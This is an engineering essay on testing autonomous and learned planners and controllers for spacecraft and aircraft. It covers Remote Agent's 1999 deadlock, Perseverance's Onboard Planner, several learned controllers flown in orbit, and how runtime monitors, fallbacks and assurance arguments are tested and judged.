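A NASA experiment in May 1999 showed how much thorough testing can miss. During the experiment, a set of programs called Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe, which had launched the previous October. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes Remote Agent's three parts. A search-based planner turned goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, into a timed plan. The Executive broke the plan down into commands and carried them out. Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults. Remote Agent did not learn from data,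 but it produced command sequences that nobody had reviewed, so its testers faced much the same problem as the testers of a learned planner.

The envelope around Remote Agent was a single command, from the ground or from the probe's fault protection, that would switch it off. The team concluded that, with this switch in place, Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or transmission capacity, or by issuing improper commands. To test the danger from overuse, they made Remote Agent run a script that deliberately used up those resources. To check for improper commands, engineers reviewed the commands from the expected scenarios, and software compared them with the flight rules.

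The Remote Agent team could run few realistic tests. One testbed with flight hardware could run only ten tests in four weeks, because it ran no faster than real time and other teams needed it. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues call their solution a pyramid of tests. They ran hundreds of tests on simple simulators, including many with faults, and repeated them for each major software release, but ran only 22 different tests on the three more realistic testbeds.

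Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May. The team was alarmed almost at once, because the planner's search for its first plan was following a different path than in a ground test the day before. The file listing the target asteroids turned out to differ between the spacecraft and the testbed. The planner still produced a correct plan. When the team simulated a camera switch stuck on, the planner made a new plan that allowed for the fault.

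At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. Plan execution had stopped, although the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team used the Executive's low-level commands to collect information. They then ended the run, having met about 70% of the experiment's objectives. By late afternoon they had found the fault.

The team wrote a correction for the fault, and overnight they designed and tested a six-hour run to meet the remaining objectives. The Deep Space 1 project accepted the new run but rejected the correction because it had not been tested enough. The fault seemed very unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team had prepared a procedure in case it did.

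Friday's run met the remaining objectives, but a second fault appeared. A reading about the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error did no harm this time. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented it. The team had known about this weakness but considered it outside the scope of an experiment.

### Two tasks waiting for each other

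Tuesday's fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two tasks happen to take turns in a particular order. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how it happened. Two tasks in the Executive, here called A and B, repeatedly signalled each other and waited for a signal back. A counter kept track of the signals, so that a task would not wait for one that had arrived while it was busy. The tasks could still block each other:

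1. A compares the counter with the value it saw last time. The value hasn't changed, so A is about to wait for a signal from B.
2. Before A starts waiting, the computer switches to B.
3. B sends its signal, and the counter increases by one. The signal wakes any task that is waiting for it, but A is not waiting yet.
4. B goes on to wait for A's next signal.
5. The computer switches back to A, which has already checked the counter. A starts waiting for a signal that B has already sent.

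Neither task can now continue, which is called a deadlock. The fix is to put the check and the start of the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code during which the computer cannot switch to the other task.

Havelund and colleagues had found an error of this form two years earlier. In 1997 they translated part of the Executive, about 3,000 lines of code, into a 500-line model and analysed it with the SPIN model checker. They found five errors, four of which arose from tasks interrupting each other in unexpected ways. One was in a task that monitored the spacecraft's state for inconsistencies. The task could check its counter, find nothing new and go to sleep just after an inconsistency had appeared. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, but SPIN took at most about 20 seconds to check each version.

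The 1997 result did not prevent the failure in flight, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis ended, in a part of the software it did not cover. Havelund and colleagues were evaluating model checking and had neither the task nor the resources to check all of Remote Agent. But even without a model checker, programmers who find such an error can search the rest of the code for the same pattern, and look for it again whenever they add code.

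The weekend after the flight, Havelund and colleagues tested whether their methods could have caught the fault. One group read the Executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, without being told where the first suspected an error, built a model of those lines and found the deadlock by Sunday. However, both groups knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members of both recognised the pattern from 1997, so the test was only partly blind.

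### Why thousands of runs missed it

The team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the deadlock, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). But 3,000 successful runs only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 per run, assuming the flight is like the tests.

Repeated testing may not reveal a race condition. The deadlock could occur only if the computer switched tasks in the brief interval between the check and the wait. Testers could not control when it switched, and the timing depended on what else was running, which differed between the spacecraft and the testbeds. The steps of two ten-step tasks can interleave in 184,756 orders. Repeating a test mostly repeats the common orders, while a model checker also covers the rare ones.

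The testers had also concentrated on Remote Agent's descriptions of the spacecraft, and only incidentally tested the general-purpose programs that used those descriptions. Bernard and colleagues consider this reasonable for code that has worked unchanged for years, but not for newer code. A team with a learned planner could easily make the same mistake by spending most of its testing effort on the network and little on the code that feeds it data, stops it and restarts it.

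The planner's tests had gaps too. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time and the length of a turn. Even three values for each would give about 3.5 billion combinations. The testers chose 126 tests that together covered every permitted pair of tested values, and another 119 that each changed one value from a case known to work. These tests found 88% of the known errors that led to an incorrect plan or to no plan in time, but only half of those in the planner's search engine and interfaces.

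The team's tests missed an error that depended on a combination of three values: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of a turn between them. The team found the error by chance. They had also tested turns of only up to 20 minutes, although real turns could take more than an hour.

A late schedule change cut the main scenario from six days to two. This left less slack between activities, and the planner ran out of time more often. The team did not have time to redo the whole test set, so they identified 25 moments at which a new plan would have a different structure and ran 88 tests at or around them. They found two more errors. The planner would still have failed to find a plan in time for about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team wrote a procedure for that case.

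The team could find those 25 moments because they understood the planner's rules. A network has no readable rules, so engineers can instead use adaptive stress testing, in which a search program varies the starting conditions and disturbances and concentrates on runs that come close to failure. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the share of stress tests that fail is a poor estimate of how often the planner would fail in service, because the program favors difficult cases.

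### The Onboard Planner's 182 tests

More than 20 years later, JPL had to test a search-based planner for the Perseverance rover, a much more complicated vehicle. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that the team completed 35 verification activities, each a set of related tests, with 182 test cases in total. The team reported 59 problems during testing, and another six anomalies appeared in flight. Waldram's count of 25 also includes problems with ground software.

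The team used four test venues, which differ in how much of the rover is real.

| Venue | What is real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Trying out tests quickly |
| Workstation Test Set | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests |
| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and computer | Timing, and heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Complete activities, such as driving and taking pictures |

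The Workstation Test Set runs six to eight times faster than real time and can run several tests at once. A single test often covered more than one Martian day, so the team also automated the setup, execution and much of the analysis.

In addition to testing the scheduler, its developers proved that it always finishes. They showed that each part does a limited amount of work. This analysis also led them to change how the scheduler decides when to start heating. An early version used a numerical search that might not end, so they replaced it with a table lookup that takes the same short time whatever the input.

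Heating caused several of the most serious problems in testing. The rover has to warm a motor before using it, which takes more time and energy on a cold morning than in the afternoon. If two activities use the same motor, the second may need less heating or none. Some devices cannot be heated at all at certain times of day. If the rover goes into sleep mode while a heater is on, a separate unit takes over control of the heater from the main computer. If heating stops early, the software cannot reliably determine how far the heat has spread. The planner therefore has to predict temperatures that depend on its own earlier decisions.

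For these tests, the team fed false temperatures into the simulated sensors and the separate heater unit, and changed the heating tables to produce particular schedules. Some tests needed the real flight computer. The results led to software corrections in some cases and new rules for operators in others.

Heating also shows why the team could not rely on scenario tests, which run a realistic day from beginning to end. Earlier planners on two Earth-orbiting spacecraft, EO-1 and IPEX, had been tested largely this way. But Perseverance is more complex, its surroundings vary more, and its activities are less predictable. In flight, the planner has run its scheduler between 5 and 55 times a day, about 16 times on average. If each of 16 runs had only two possible outcomes, a single day could unfold in 65,536 ways.

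The team therefore tested individual functions first. In one case described by Parjan and Gaines, activity C could start only if A had succeeded and B had finished. The tester forced A to fail, and C correctly disappeared from the schedule. D and E still ran because their conditions allowed for an earlier activity never being scheduled. A realistic scenario might never produce that failure at that moment.

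Second, the team tested the planner on scenarios converted from real plans from the rover's first several hundred days on Mars. Reich and Chien say these replaced formal Monte Carlo tests, in which a computer varies the conditions at random. The real plans made the tests more realistic, but people had written them for fixed start times, so they may have under-represented the tightly packed days that a flexible planner makes possible. Remote Agent's planner had run into trouble on a tightly packed schedule.

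Parjan and Gaines (2024) instead report 32 verification activities, 154 requirements and 57 anomalies found in testing. Their paper covers only the planner's first release, while the 2025 talk also covers the second, which let the rover use saved energy for optional activities. The added release explains why the talk lists more activities and problems, but not why it lists fewer requirements (139 instead of 154). The talk counts requirements together with items of software guidance, so the two lists probably divide the same material differently. Neither total alone is much evidence of how thorough the tests were.

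The team also built a diagnostic program that reruns the scheduling code on Earth from the conditions recorded in flight, so engineers can trace each step of a decision. This approach would also work for a fixed, deterministic network if the vehicle recorded every input exactly. Engineers could then reproduce a strange decision, though they would still have to find out why the network made it.

### From simple simulations to flight hardware

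Hobbs and colleagues used a similar test pyramid for their CubeSat's learned waypoint planner. They began with thousands of runs on a simulation that uses textbook equations of motion, including combinatorial and adaptive stress tests, and continued with a more detailed model of the satellite. Then they ran ten tests with the flight processor and eight with more of the flight hardware.

In the processor tests, the planner ran on the same type of computer as in orbit and exchanged messages with a simulated satellite. The hardware tests added a duplicate of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove real reaction wheels. The simulation calculated the satellite's motion from the board's data and sent the new state back to the planner.

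Hobbs and colleagues stress that this loop has to be closed, meaning that the planner's decisions affect the data it receives next. Engineers often test flight software by playing recorded data into it, which shows whether it runs and how long it takes. But if the planner turns the satellite the wrong way, the recorded data will still show it turning the right way.

The processor tests revealed two problems. The planner was sending new attitudes too often, so the satellite had no time to settle between turns. The calculation of the attitude commands also contained an error. Both problems affected how the planner worked with the rest of the satellite, and thousands of runs in the simple simulation had not removed them. That simulation did represent the satellite's motion well. When the team later repeated the tests from the flight's actual starting conditions, the simulated attitudes were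 mostly within 5 degrees of the measured ones.

Eight hardware runs are too few to estimate how often the planner fails. Even if all eight had succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. The runs are meant to find faults in timing, wiring and message formats, many of which would show up in almost every run. The failure rate has to be estimated from the simulations, so it matters that they match the hardware.

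The tests support the second claim, about the planner's performance, and part of the third. Hobbs and colleagues had not yet injected faults such as a broken sensor or actuator, so their published tests do not show what happens when the monitor has to stop the planner during such a fault.

### Breaking the envelope on purpose

A well-trained planner may rarely trip the monitor, so normal tests provide little evidence about the envelope. Testers can replace the planner with a script that issues bad commands, and then disrupt the monitor and fallback as well. The table below applies this approach to the docking craft, which moves at 0.2 m/s and has a limit of 6.4 metres at that speed. Unless otherwise noted, all thrusters work, the craft holds its speed for the 3 seconds before braking starts, and its position estimate is exact.

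| Purpose | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Check for false trips | Fly normally to 5 metres at 0.16 m/s | The monitor does not trip |
| Trip the monitor | Hold 0.2 m/s past the limit | The monitor trips at 6.4 metres, and the craft stops 3.8 metres from the target |
| Trip the monitor | Make the planner use all the processor time it can get | The monitor still runs on schedule |
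| Delay the monitor | Increase the total delay one second at a time | The craft still stops in time with a delay of 8 seconds |
| Blind the monitor | Freeze the range reading at 8 metres | A health check detects the fault within 8 seconds, before the craft reaches its limit |
| Blind the monitor | Remove a single message | The monitor recognises that its last reading is out of date |
| Break the fallback | Jam one braking thruster just before the trip | The craft stops 1.8 metres from the target |
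| Break the fallback | Crash its software as it takes over | A restart or a second fallback begins braking within 19 seconds |
| Test the return of control | Repeat the bad command after the craft has stopped | The backup keeps control |

The first test is easy to leave out, but without it a monitor that trips all the time would look excellent. Removing the message recreates Remote Agent's second fault.

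The delay test is most useful if the testers keep lengthening the delay until the craft fails. The worst case assumes that the planner accelerates throughout the delay and that the position error is half a metre. The craft then needs 6.3 metres to stop with an 8-second delay and 6.9 metres with a 9-second delay, so it should fail at about 9 seconds. If it fails at 5 seconds, it has still met its 3-second requirement, but the engineers' calculation has left something out.

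Testers also need to combine faults. Under the same worst-case conditions, the craft can stop within 6.4 metres if it loses one braking thruster, or if the delay grows from 3 seconds to 4. If both happen, it needs 7.1 metres and could hit the target. The engineers would then have to either increase the limit or show that the delay can never reach 4 seconds.

Testing every pair of faults is a sensible minimum, but it can miss errors like the one in Remote Agent's planner, which depended on three values. Speed, delay and braking together determine the stopping distance, so testers should try every combination of those three. Combinations of faults that have no common effect need less testing.

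The timing of each fault also matters. A test that always trips the monitor ten seconds into a run could miss a race condition at the handover, such as a new plan arriving just as the backup takes control. In simulation, testers can repeat the run and trip the monitor slightly later each time, until they have covered the whole approach. They can also run a model checker on a model of the handover logic, which would cover orders of events that the simulation never produces. They can then use the few hardware runs for the cases that came closest to failure and those that depend most on real timing.

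After any later change to the software, the team must decide which tests to repeat. In the months before Remote Agent flew, a review board considered 66 proposed changes and rejected 18, including six of the last ten, because there was less and less time to retest. The team handled some known errors by restricting the scenario so that they would not appear. Automated tests make it more practical to correct such errors. When Perseverance received a new software release during the first test campaign, the testers reran a large part of their procedures on it. They hoped to select a representative set to run automatically after each change.

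## Introducing the planner in flight, and what flights have shown

Ground tests always leave something out, so operators have good reason not to trust a planner that has never flown. But they cannot learn how it behaves in flight until they trust it enough to fly it. Hobbs and colleagues call this the trust gap. A team can close it by giving the planner a little authority at a time, and never more than the vehicle could survive if the planner misused it:

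1. Run the planner without authority. It receives live data on the flight processor and records the commands it would have sent, while the conventional planner stays in control.
2. Give it control for a few minutes, on tasks where any outcome is harmless, and practise taking control away.
3. Let it run one full cycle, such as a day or an orbit, with all the eclipses, radio contacts and periods of sleep that this includes.
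4. Widen its choices one kind at a time, for example by letting it change when activities start before it may change their order.

Running the planner without authority to act lets the team find false alarms without interrupting the mission. The monitor can still check each command the planner would have sent, and if it trips falsely 8.6 times a day, the team will find out within a day or two. NASA's Langley engineers flew their drone system this way 61 times before they let it command the autopilot.

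The weakness of this step is that, as in a ground test with recorded data, the planner's commands never move the vehicle. Suppose the docking craft's learned planner would have thrust towards the target for 10 seconds, while the conventional planner let the craft coast. One minute after the start of that thrust, the craft would have been 5.5 metres closer to the target than it really is. The team can simulate what would have happened from each recorded state, but only a flight in which the learned planner controls the craft can test how it responds to the real effects of its own commands.

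Before each new step, the team should explain every trip so far. The cause may be a planner mistake, a failed sensor or a limit that was too strict. If the planner or the fallback was at fault, the team should go back a step. It should also look at runs without trips. If the docking craft's closest approach to its limit shrinks from 2 metres to 30 centimetres over ten runs, the team should find out why before it widens the planner's authority.

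### Thirty minutes on Mars, then a whole day

Perseverance's team introduced its search-based Onboard Planner in much this way, under the motto "crawl, walk, run". Before regular use, staff rehearsed for two weeks in August 2023 with a nearly identical rover on Earth. They wrote a plan on the real timetable, ran it on the test rover, and used the results to plan the next sol. Of the seven technical objectives Waldram lists for the rehearsal, the team fully met six and partly met the other, which was to keep heating a device during the handover from one plan to the next.

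On Mars, the planner's authority grew in five stages.

| Stage | What the planner controlled | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | About 30 minutes of dummy activities that moved no mechanism | Starting activities early or late, aborting one that ran too long, and switching off a plan |
| Second trial | Dummy activities around radio contacts, shutdowns and wake-ups | Heating for selected activities, with the rover awake and asleep |
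| Third trial | One whole sol | Real science and engineering activities |
| First release | Start times and durations, with the order fixed | Daily use, from 5 October 2023 |
| Second release | The order as well, within the operators' constraints | Longer drives and optional activities |

In the first half-hour on Mars, the team tested the planner and also showed that it could take control away from it, by aborting an activity and switching off a plan. The team did this before the planner had commanded any motors. If the team had only watched the planner work correctly, it would not have known whether these controls worked until a real problem occurred.

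The trials confirmed that the results of earlier tests, most of which had used only software, held on the real rover. They were less useful for testing the daily routine, because the team had prepared the plans long in advance. Waldram describes other measures for that routine. More than 150 people took part in seven training sessions, and a specialist in the planner's behaviour joined the daily shifts for about the first six months.

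The first release cautiously kept activities in a fixed order, so the rover often could not use the time and energy it saved. After critical fixes to bugs and procedures, the team's highest priority was therefore to lift the restrictions it had imposed. Under the second release, the rover once filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day for seeing them. The team will permanently leave other functions off, including one that lets activities expand to fill spare time, because it judged that their benefits would not justify the work of testing them and learning to use them.

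By December 2025, according to Chien, the planner had operated for over 400 plans covering more than 700 sols. It had carried out more than 12,000 activities, and the rover had driven over 20 kilometres under its control.

A detailed count of anomalies is available only up to January 2025. By then the planner had run 7,810 activities, and six of the 25 anomaly reports concerned activities that failed, or about one such report per 1,300 activities. More than half of the problems in those six came from heating data, which people prepared on the ground with new and imperfect tools. One report concerned a flaw that appeared when operators activated a plan in an unusual way, over a UHF radio link, and the rover rejected the file.

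One of the limits also had a side effect in flight. The planner must not let the battery charge past 99.999%. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, so the planner keeps the main computer awake to use up energy when the battery is nearly full. This drains the battery further than the older method, which turned the surplus into heat in resistors. The extra drain doesn't endanger the rover, but it wastes some of the energy the planner was meant to save.

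Waldram describes no case in which fault protection had to stop the planner. After 700 sols, there is good evidence that the planner works on Mars, but most of its protection has rarely been needed.

### Four learned systems in orbit

Learned systems have much shorter flight records. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that turned the German satellite InnoCube. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes another that flew on the Astrobee robot. Hobbs and colleagues' CubeSat carried a learned planner, and the CubeSat that Lupu and colleagues used to track the Moon carried a learned perception model.

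| System | What the learned part chose | Time in control | Conventional controller for comparison | Did the protection take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeLaR on InnoCube | Torques for three reaction wheels | Up to 15 minutes per session | The satellite's own, in flight | No |
| APIARY on Astrobee | Forces and torques on the robot | About 7 minutes in all | The robot's own, in simulation and on the ground | Once |
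| Waypoint planner on a CubeSat | Attitudes to turn to | Within one orbit | None | Left to a later paper |
| Moon tracking on a CubeSat | The Moon's position in an image | At least 3 minutes in each of six runs | None | No case reported |

Three of the four experiments only turned a satellite, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest two reasons why such experiments came early. Training is simpler because rotation has three degrees of freedom, while full motion has six. Mistakes are also usually easier to manage, since a satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or contact with the ground but operators can usually handle that more easily than a collision.

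### Thirteen turns on InnoCube

InnoCube weighs 4.2 kg and orbits at about 520 km. LeLaR sets its wheel torques once a second. At first, operators could run LeLaR only while the satellite was passing over a ground station, for at most 12 minutes. In the first such test, on 30 October 2025, LeLaR brought the satellite within one degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds. Later sessions ran from stored commands with nobody watching, and the team limited them to 15 minutes for safety and to save power.

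The protection, called the Safety Cage, has two parts. One limits the wheels' torque and speed, keeping the speed below a tenth of the wheels' maximum. The other, a monitor, runs in parallel and shuts the controller off if a measurement exceeds its limit, for example if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. The satellite then drifts with its wheels idle until an operator resets it. This is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and gains energy even when it tumbles.

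The clipping alone could not have guaranteed that rotation around the satellite's long axis stayed within its limit, so the satellite also depends on the monitor there. The paper's figures for the wheels and the satellite imply that a wheel that starts from rest and reaches its 1,500 rpm limit can spin the satellite at about 12 degrees per second around either of its crosswise axes. The long axis is easier to turn, so even a lower wheel limit of 700 rpm allows about 24 degrees per second. The monitor and the controller both rely on the satellite's gyroscopes, so a gyroscope that read too low could cause errors in both.

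In December 2025, Djebko and colleagues gave LeLaR and the satellite's default controller the same two lists of turns. A turn succeeded if the satellite came within one degree on every axis and stayed there for 15 seconds.

| Test | LeLaR | Default controller |
|---|---|---|
| One turn, repeated | 7 of 7, in 44 to 96 seconds | 3 of 7, in 66 to 74 seconds |
| Various turns | 6 of 6, in 52 to 124 seconds | 2 of 6, in 78 and 134 seconds |

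The conditions of this test favored the learned controller. The satellite's most demanding original task needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, so its designers had not tuned the default controller for precision. LeLaR's training rewarded it for coming within one degree, the same threshold used in the test. With a threshold of two degrees, the default controller would have completed all 13 turns, and it moved more smoothly than LeLaR. A conventional controller tuned for one degree might have done as well as LeLaR. Djebko and colleagues present the results as context rather than a direct comparison.

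The accuracy figures also cover only relative motion. The team estimated attitude by adding up the gyroscope readings, without a star tracker to correct them, so the reported error doesn't include any gyroscope drift.

LeLaR also worked on hardware that differed from its simulation, which is the stronger result. The wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after they were switched on, and later one wheel stopped responding for several seconds at low speed. Training had included neither fault. The repeated turns took 66 seconds on average, compared with 34 in simulation, but every one reached its target.

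The Safety Cage never had to shut LeLaR off. Before these sessions, the team had retrained the network to avoid fast turns by penalizing rotation above 10 degrees per second. That was sensible, but it made a shutdown even less likely. Operators could have tested the shutdown by lowering the rotation limit. Some of the repeated turns covered 120 degrees in 44 seconds, so a limit of one degree per second should have tripped the monitor during an ordinary turn.

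### Astrobee's first docking attempt

Of the four systems, only APIARY has published results that include the onboard protection taking over. On 27 May 2025, a learned controller replaced the standard one on Astrobee, a robot inside the International Space Station. The controller received the robot's velocity and its distance and angle from the goal, and set the force and torque, which existing software turned into fan commands. In about seven minutes, the robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and tried twice to dock.

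During the first docking attempt, the robot's position error exceeded the threshold the team had set for the learned controller. The software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, and the learned controller docked the robot during a loss of signal with the ground.

This is the Simplex arrangement working in orbit, and the robot was unharmed. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause from the available data but suspect a problem with the robot's estimate of its position. If they are right, the learned controller may have been working correctly, because a sudden jump in that estimate can make the error look large even if the robot is on course.

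A faulty estimate would also have affected the fallback, because the standard controller uses the same estimate to hold the robot still. The controller could have held the robot at the wrong point, or moved it into a wall as the estimate drifted. Neither happened, and at Astrobee's low speed a bump might have done little damage. But the flight shows only that the switch to the fallback worked once, not that the fallback is unaffected by the fault that may have triggered it.

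A failure in a short flight should not have surprised the team. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same controller ended within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal in 92% of simulated runs. If each of the eight manoeuvres in flight had an independent 92% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure would be 49%.

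The 92% success rate depended heavily on training the network gradually, starting with easy moves and then adding longer distances, larger turns and changes in the robot's mass. A network trained on varied goals from the start succeeded in fewer than 10% of runs. The gradual training also prepared the controller for carrying equipment. In tests on Earth, the robot floated on air bearings over a granite table and undocked both with and without its robotic arm attached.

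The learned controller was less accurate than the one it replaced. In simulation and on the granite table, it drifted sideways and turned when it should have moved straight, though it stayed within the robot's tolerances. In orbit, it stopped short of the half-metre mark when undocking, again within tolerance. Chapin and colleagues compared that flight with a simulation of the standard controller, so they did not show how it would have performed under the same conditions. Present evidence gives no reason to prefer the learned controller for these simple moves. Its developers hope that wide variation in training will make such controllers better at harder tasks, such as carrying an object of unknown mass.

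### A planner that avoided the Sun by itself

Unlike the two controllers, the waypoint planner on Hobbs and colleagues' CubeSat had to choose between pointing accurately and keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun, and it gave up accurate pointing. AFRL (2026) announced what is probably the same flight in July 2026, and reports that the network completed its task within a single orbit and without human intervention.

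Hobbs and colleagues compared the flight with their ground tests but not with a conventional planner. A good comparison would be the simple rule of pointing in the assigned direction unless the Sun is within 45 degrees of it, and otherwise pointing as close to it as the Sun limit allows. If the Sun is 20 degrees from the assigned direction, this rule gives a pointing error of 25 degrees, within the mission's limit of 30. If the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the assigned direction, no planner can meet both limits. A network would have to use less effort or move more smoothly than this rule to justify the extra testing.

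The published flight data also don't show whether the guardrails work, because the planner respected the Sun limit without help. Hobbs and colleagues held back the guardrail results for a separate paper because the analysis was too long to include. Those results will be most useful if they cover commands that the guardrails had to change, and not just a flight in which they were switched on.

### Seven attempts to follow the Moon

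The Moon-tracking experiment went badly for two months before it went well. A conventional filter smoothed the learned perception model's estimate of the Moon's position before it reached the conventional pointing software. The error in the table is the average distance between that estimated position and the centre of the 640-pixel-wide picture over the first three minutes.

| Date | What changed | Average error |
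|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | First attempt | The software crashed |
| 10 December | Second attempt | 168 pixels |
| 6 January 2026 | Newly trained weights | 200 pixels |
| 9 January | More recent camera frames | 580 pixels |
| 10 January | Twice as many frames, gain cut from 2 to 1, smoother commands | 177 pixels |
| 26 January | Gain cut to 0.5, extra smoothing removed | 7 pixels |
| 30 January | Same settings | 14 pixels |

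Most of the improvement came from conventional settings, not from the learned model. At the end of the three minutes on 9 January, the filter's estimate of the Moon's position was 2,357 pixels from the centre, far outside the image. In some of the early runs, Lupu and colleagues had not limited the estimate to the image. A one-line limit would have stopped the software from tracking the Moon at a position the camera could not see.

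A wrong turn did little harm because the satellite has no thrusters, its antennas work in nearly every direction, and the flight computer normally cuts power to the experiment within an hour. If the battery or the electronics had left their safe range, the satellite could have entered safe mode and switched the experiment off. Lupu and colleagues do not report that any of these safeguards had to act. The task was a good choice for an early flight because the team could make mistakes, study them and fly again a few days later.

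As with the waypoint planner, there is no comparison with a conventional method. A satellite that knows its attitude and orbit can calculate where the Moon is without a camera. The last two runs showed that a model trained in orbit could steer a satellite, which was the aim of the experiment, but not that this is the best way to find the Moon.

### Dogfights with a pilot on board

A crew can give an aircraft a kind of protection that an uncrewed satellite lacks. Since December 2022, learned agents have flown the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues later tested their guardrails. The agents decide how to manoeuvre against an opponent and also issue the flying commands, so they act as both planner and controller. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported in April 2024 that the agents had made 21 test flights by September 2023, including mock dogfights against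 an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

The programme widened the agents' authority in steps. The agents practised defence, then attack, and then flew nose-to-nose passes in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other. Pilots on board the X-62A could switch the agent off at any time, but according to DARPA they never needed to during the dogfights.

That is encouraging evidence about the agents, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Changing the software this quickly helps development, but it makes a safe flight in December weaker evidence about the version that flies in September.

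The pilots' record is also hard to transfer to a spacecraft, because a pilot can look out of the window, notice that a manoeuvre feels wrong and judge whether to stop it, whereas an automatic monitor has only the sensors and limits its designers gave it. The later guardrail flights on the same aircraft did test such automatic protection. In those flights, the human pilot provoked bobbing and small excesses in g-load that a well-behaved agent might never have exposed.

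### What the companies report about Hivemind

The most ambitious satellite test so far is also the hardest to judge. Shield AI (2026), a defence company, announced on 24 August that its AI pilot Hivemind had run in orbit for the first time, on a NOVI Space satellite. Military Periscope's *Shield AI and Sedaro Test Artificial Intelligence on NOVI Satellite* (2026), which relies on the company's account, reports that Hivemind executed 189 commands in 24 hours, or one every 7.6 minutes on average. Hivemind managed images, pointing and the satellite's health while leading a constellation of six satellites. It ran alongside an onboard autonomy framework from the simulation company Sedaro.

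A day of control would be much longer than any session of LeLaR or APIARY, and the range of tasks is closer to a planner's work than to a controller's. But the number of commands doesn't measure their quality. To judge the pilot, outsiders would need to know how many of its commands were good and how conventional software would have done on the same day. They would also need to know how many commands the protection blocked, and why, to judge how well it worked. It is also unclear from the label "AI pilot" which decisions came from a learned model.

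Another reason Hivemind's authority is uncertain is that NOVI's operators may have approved its commands during the test. Shield AI says their verification and validation made the demonstration possible, but this could mean they only checked the software beforehand. If they also approved commands, Hivemind was closer to a system that makes suggestions than one with real control.

The companies also report that related tests with Sedaro's simulation software improved the satellite's success rate in starting contact through the Iridium network by 8 percentage points. That could mean a rise from 90% to 98%, which would remove most failures, or from 10% to 18%, in which case most attempts would still fail.

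### Making the protection act on purpose

As in ground tests, the team should trip the monitor deliberately, starting in the short trials, while the planner still has little authority. Otherwise, the first trip in flight may come during a real emergency. Each test must be realistic enough to exercise the monitor and fallback, but leave enough margin for the vehicle to survive if both fail.

One way to test the monitor and fallback in flight is to give the monitor an imaginary obstacle. For the docking craft, the team could set the target's position in the monitor 20 metres too close and replace the planner with a script that holds 0.2 m/s. The monitor should trip 6.4 metres from the imaginary target, which is 26.4 metres from the real one. With all thrusters working, the craft should stop 3.8 metres from the imaginary target, or 23.8 metres from the real one. If the fallback's software crashes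 as it takes over, there are almost two minutes to start braking before a collision becomes unavoidable, compared with 19 seconds at the real limit.

The imaginary target must not make the craft less safe, so the monitor should also keep tracking the real target and act on whichever is closer. If somebody then enters the wrong position or forgets to remove the imaginary target, the craft becomes more cautious than it needs to be.

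The team can then repeat the ground tests for returning control and for a lost braking thruster before letting the learned planner fly the same approach. The team should also move the imaginary target closer to the real one in stages, from 20 metres to 10 and then 5, because a range sensor that works well at 26 metres may be blinded by reflections at 11.

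## Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

A team that has flown its planner in stages and tripped its monitor on purpose has thousands of test results. A reviewer, who may work for the mission, a customer or a regulator, then has to accept or refuse the system. To decide, the reviewer needs an assurance argument, which starts from a claim such as "the craft will not collide with its target", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one. A list of passed tests is not enough, because it does not show which dangers nobody tested.

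### The argument to demand

The docking craft will not hit its target if it always starts braking in time. Its 6.4-metre limit depends on assumptions, such as a delay of at most 3 seconds, and the software can check some of them in flight. If the software measures a delay of 3.5 seconds, the craft needs 6.8 metres, and the safety argument fails until somebody changes the limit or shortens the delay.

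| Claim | Evidence to ask for | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The limits cover the hazards | A trace from each hazard to a limit, a check and a response | A hazard that leads to no limit |
| The limits leave enough margin | The calculation, with measured delays, errors and braking | Figures that come only from the simulator that trained the planner |
| The monitor is independent | A list of everything it shares with the planner, and the effect of each shared fault | Separate code on top of the same sensors and map |
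| The fallback works | Runs from the edge of the permitted states, with faults, to a condition where the vehicle can stay | Tests that a pilot ended early |
| Rollback works | A timed rehearsal with the version about to fly | A procedure that nobody has carried out |
| The assumptions still hold | A measurement in flight for each one, and a response if it fails | An assumption that nothing on board can check |

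Brat and Pai recommend tracing each of the monitor's requirements to the code that implements it, and tracing the code back to a requirement. The backward trace exposes code that no requirement calls for. They also want engineers to analyse how the monitor itself could cause harm, and to record its data for later investigations.

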